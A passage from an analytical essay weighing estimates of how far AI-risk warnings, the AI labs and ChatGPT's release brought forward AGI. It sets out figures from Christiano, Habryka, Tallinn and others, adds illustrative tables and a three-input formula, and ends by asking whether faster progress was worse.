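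In a separate exchange that year about Anthropic alone, a critic guessed that over nine months the company's existence had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months, mainly because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier than it would have without a competitor. He thought hardly anyone else was close to those two companies, which was doubtful because Google had a chatbot too.

The lowest figures come from Paul Christiano's argument with Habryka in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had helped AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. He put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, a broad count that included much of Google's and Microsoft's internal spending. Christiano replied that a 2 to 5 per cent increase in investment might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than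 a week if it lasted only a year. He expected a delay of one to four weeks if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

Habryka thought that money attracted by ChatGPT would matter three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. If the effect grows in proportion, Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks becomes three to ten weeks. Habryka also raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. With that increase, the speed-up would still be under four months.

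| Speed-up | What is imagined away | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 week | 2–5% of AI investment for one year | Christiano |
| 1–2 weeks | 2–5% of AI investment, lasting longer | Christiano |
| 1–4 weeks | The release of ChatGPT | Christiano |
| 3–5 months | Anthropic, over nine months | A critic of Anthropic |
| Under 4 years | A ten-year head start in AGI research | The commenter who questioned Habryka |
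| About 5 years | The influence of rationalists | An angry commenter |
| Over 10 years (3% chance) | The influence of people close to the rationalists | Habryka |

The milestone in each row is AGI or something about as powerful. Christiano's estimate of a few weeks is for the effect of the ChatGPT release, while the angry commenter's estimate of five years is for the effect of the rationalists. Both could be right, because OpenAI, GPT-3 and a nearly finished GPT-4 would still exist without the ChatGPT release, but none of them might exist without the rationalists.

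All of these people were connected to the events. Christiano had developed the training method that critics said made ChatGPT possible, so a low figure suited him. Habryka ran the forum where much of the discussion of AI risk took place, which could have biased his estimate in either direction, because a large figure makes his community look both harmful and important. The estimators also read and answered each other, so similar figures from several of them would not be independent evidence.

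### Why a late start might not mean a late finish

The commenter who questioned Habryka gave the fullest argument for a modest speed-up. He accepted that worried people might have started serious work on AGI ten years early, but thought this had changed the date the work started much more than the date AGI would be finished.

The commenter argued that without DeepMind or OpenAI, gamers would still have paid for better graphics chips, and other large industries would still have wanted faster computers. In 2023 a shop would still have sold something like Nvidia's 4090 gaming card, probably with fewer of the parts designed for neural networks. As computing became cheaper, more people could have afforded to try training a large model, until one of them got a striking result and persuaded investors to pay for more. He had experimented with unusual AI projects for fun, and thought he would almost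 certainly have noticed the opportunity himself.

The late starters would then have moved quickly, because they would have had much better chips. He expected them to reach AGI less than 48 months after it arrives in our world, a gap long enough for one or two extra generations of chips. He also doubted that the real head start was as long as ten years.

A simplified example shows how ten years can shrink to four. Suppose AGI needs both good enough chips and a series of discoveries that researchers have to make in order. As with the Soviet bomb, the slower of the two sets the date:

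arrival = the later of (chips ready, start of research + years of discoveries)

Suppose the chips are ready in year 20 whatever AI researchers do. The table compares research that starts in year 0 with research that starts in year 10.

| Discoveries take | Arrival if research starts in year 0 | Arrival if research starts in year 10 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Year 20 | Year 20 | None |
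| 14 years | Year 20 | Year 24 | 4 years |
| 20 years | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 years |

In the middle row, the early researchers finish their discoveries in year 14 and then wait six years for chips. The late researchers don't have to wait, so they recover six of the ten years. In the bottom row, nobody waits for chips, so the late researchers recover nothing.

The argument's weakest assumption is that the chips would have arrived on the same date either way. Gamers paid for the early chips, but AI companies pay for the data-centre chips that train the largest models. A late starter would have had cheap gaming cards but no enormous data centres, and investors would have had to increase their spending even faster than they did. The first laboratory to try scaling would also have had no leader to copy, unlike the companies that followed GPT-3.

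### Why the delay might have been longer

The commenter also described what he understood to be Habryka's case for a large speed-up. Companies founded by people who took AGI seriously aimed at general intelligence instead of small commercial improvements. Their example made it respectable to spend millions of dollars on training a general model, which most investors would otherwise have thought silly. That spending created demand for better algorithms and chips years before ordinary business would have.

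This explains an early start well, but anyone claiming a delay of more than a decade also has to explain why nobody else would have started in the meantime. One reply to the suggestion of 10 to 40 years was that, unless chips stopped improving, the methods of 2023 would have become cheap enough within a decade for somebody to try them.

A large estimate is more plausible if each discovery depends on the one before it, because extra computing power then can't make up all the lost time, as in the bottom row of the table. The commenter didn't think AI had progressed this way. To him it looked more like people trying things at random and using designs that new hardware had made practical. He thought several designs could have performed about as well as the transformer.

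The history partly supports both views. Researchers needed something like the transformer before they could train large language models efficiently, and they needed good language models before they could teach those models to reason through reinforcement learning. But Google would probably still have invented the transformer in about 2017 without DeepMind and OpenAI, so a late starter would not have had to repeat the whole sequence.

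Anthropic's critic also expected a large effect because early gains compound. A product released a few months early attracts money and talent early, raises demand for chips, and produces AI that can help with AI research. He therefore treated his estimate of three to five months as a minimum. His opponent, who had proposed that a careful AI laboratory could do a lot of good, replied that all these things would have happened before AGI anyway, so if each comes three months early, AGI comes at most three months early.

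Both can be right, depending on whether the early product only moved later events forward or also made progress permanently faster. If AGI is ten years away and a new competitor makes everyone 5 per cent faster for the whole period, AGI arrives after about 10 ÷ 1.05 = 9.5 years. That is almost six months sooner, even if the competitor's first product came only a week early.

The critic's opponent also doubted that delaying ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by the same amount, because research would have continued in the meantime and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out. ChatGPT's release date mattered little if investors respond to the best AI they have seen, but a lot if they needed a certain number of months to react after the first AI sensation. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

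Critics of AI companies distrust the reply that speeding up AI does little harm if others would soon have done the same work. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues against it. Anthropic's critic thought people who say this are usually too sure of what others would have done, and forget that one more serious competitor encourages others to invest. Christiano, whose post Conjecture used as an example, also disagreed when someone suggested that being replaceable made his work harmless. He answered that "doing things sooner matters a lot" and that this is the main effect of most science.

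### A model with three inputs

Most of the disagreement comes down to three questions. How long was the head start, how much of it would late starters have recovered, and would there have been a head start without the warnings? A simple formula combines the answers:

expected speed-up = head start × (1 − share recovered) × probability that the warnings were needed

Suppose serious work on AGI began ten years early, late starters would have made up 60 per cent of that time, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the early start depended on the warnings. The expected speed-up is then 10 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 years. The next table changes one of these values at a time. All the inputs are illustrative.

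| Input | Low-effect value | Result | High-effect value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head start | 5 years | 1 year | 15 years | 3 years |
| Share recovered | 90% | 6 months | 30% | 3.5 years |
| Probability that the warnings were needed | 20% | 10 months | 80% | 3.2 years |

Over these ranges, catch-up affects the estimated speed-up most. Moving it from one end of its range to the other multiplies the speed-up by seven, compared with three for the head start and four for the probability. A change in catch-up matters most when recovery is nearly complete. Lowering the share recovered from 90 to 80 per cent doubles the speed-up, while lowering it from 40 to 30 per cent adds only a sixth.

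The speed-up ranges from 0.1 years, or about five weeks, with all three inputs at their low-effect values to 8.4 years with all three at their high-effect values. People who agree on how the warnings might have worked can therefore still disagree about the size of the speed-up by a factor of 84.

Under the formula, the speed-up can never be longer than the head start, so a speed-up of 10 to 40 years needs a head start of at least that long. If the early work began with DeepMind in 2010, this would mean that nobody else could have made a serious start until between 2020 and 2050. That is very hard to believe, because Google, Microsoft and Baidu were bidding for Geoffrey Hinton and his students in 2012.

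Ten years is probably too long even as a middle value. Without the worried researchers and their backers, DeepMind might have started two or three years later and a model like GPT-3 might have taken one to two years longer. With a head start of two years and the other inputs unchanged, the formula gives 0.4 years, or about five months.

The formula uses a fixed number for the share of the head start that late starters recover, but that share would depend on how long the head start was. In the earlier example with 14 years of discoveries, the early researchers had six years to spare, so late starters would have recovered all of a five-year head start, 60 per cent of a ten-year one and 40 per cent of a 15-year one. If the early researchers in the real history also had six years to spare, a head start of two or three years may have gained nothing by the time AGI arrives, but if they had no time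 to spare, it may have gained the full two or three years.

### Arguments that little changed

During the 2023 discussion, somebody listed people who would have worked on AI without LessWrong, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis. The list supports the view that neural networks would have kept improving. But it doesn't show that Sutskever would have had a laboratory willing to use most of its computing power on one language model, or that Hassabis would have found investors in 2010.

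Jaan Tallinn thought ordinary investors would have funded Anthropic without him and might even have valued it more highly. He argued that in most alternative histories they would have funded it from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people who had left OpenAI. He said that having investors who shared the founders' concerns might have helped with early recruitment, but he wasn't sure. Tallinn has money in Anthropic, so this view is convenient for him, but the experience of similar start-ups supports it. The argument is much stronger for Anthropic in 2021 than for DeepMind in 2010.

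A more general sceptic, writing in 2026, thought AI would have developed in much the same way without the AI safety movement. He pointed out that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* had already made the idea of dangerous AI familiar, and that companies had commercial reasons to make their products reliable. He admitted that he knew little about the movement's work and was reluctant to concede that his long-held doubts about it had been wrong. His examples were mostly about whether the movement had made AI safer. Another commenter replied that a stronger criticism was that the movement had made the race between AI companies start earlier and go faster. The sceptic's point about films doesn't answer this criticism, because films can't account for direct help to AI companies, such as introducing founders to investors.

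Warnings may also have slowed some work, which could make the total effect negative. They drew some researchers away from building more capable models and persuaded some governments to consider regulation. Anthropic's defender in the 2023 exchange noted that if ChatGPT had come out later, policymakers would have paid attention later too. Anyone who expects regulation to slow AI substantially would therefore subtract something from the estimated speed-up for the attention ChatGPT attracted. The three-input formula leaves this out, since it can't give a result below zero.

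### Whether faster was worse

People who agree that the warnings sped up AI by five years can still disagree about whether that was bad. Yudkowsky wrote that the launch of OpenAI "trashed humanity's chances of survival". The member of the LessWrong team who had expected a figure of 10 to 40 years wasn't willing to give up the forum's whole history to delay AI by five years. This person thought few people would have understood the alignment problem without the forum.

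Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that technical safety work adds to the harm done by warnings. Human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become popular, and its success helped start a race funded by enormous sums. He expects later alignment methods to have the same effect, because a powerful system is easier to sell if it behaves well. Armies and criminals can also adapt these methods to their own purposes. He believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

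Tallinn told his critics that things didn't seem obviously better when he imagined having refused to invest in Anthropic. He spends the proceeds of his AI investments on safety, and thinks this money is most needed if AI advances quickly. The commenter who made the catch-up argument thought AI development had been sped up by a few years, but that in exchange several leading laboratories at least claimed to care about the danger. He expected that there would have been less concern if development had started later.

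If he was right about catch-up, the later start would also have made progress more abrupt. In the example with 14 years of discoveries, starting ten years late delays AGI by four years but cuts the time between the first serious research and AGI from 20 years to 14, so people would have had six fewer years to see it coming.
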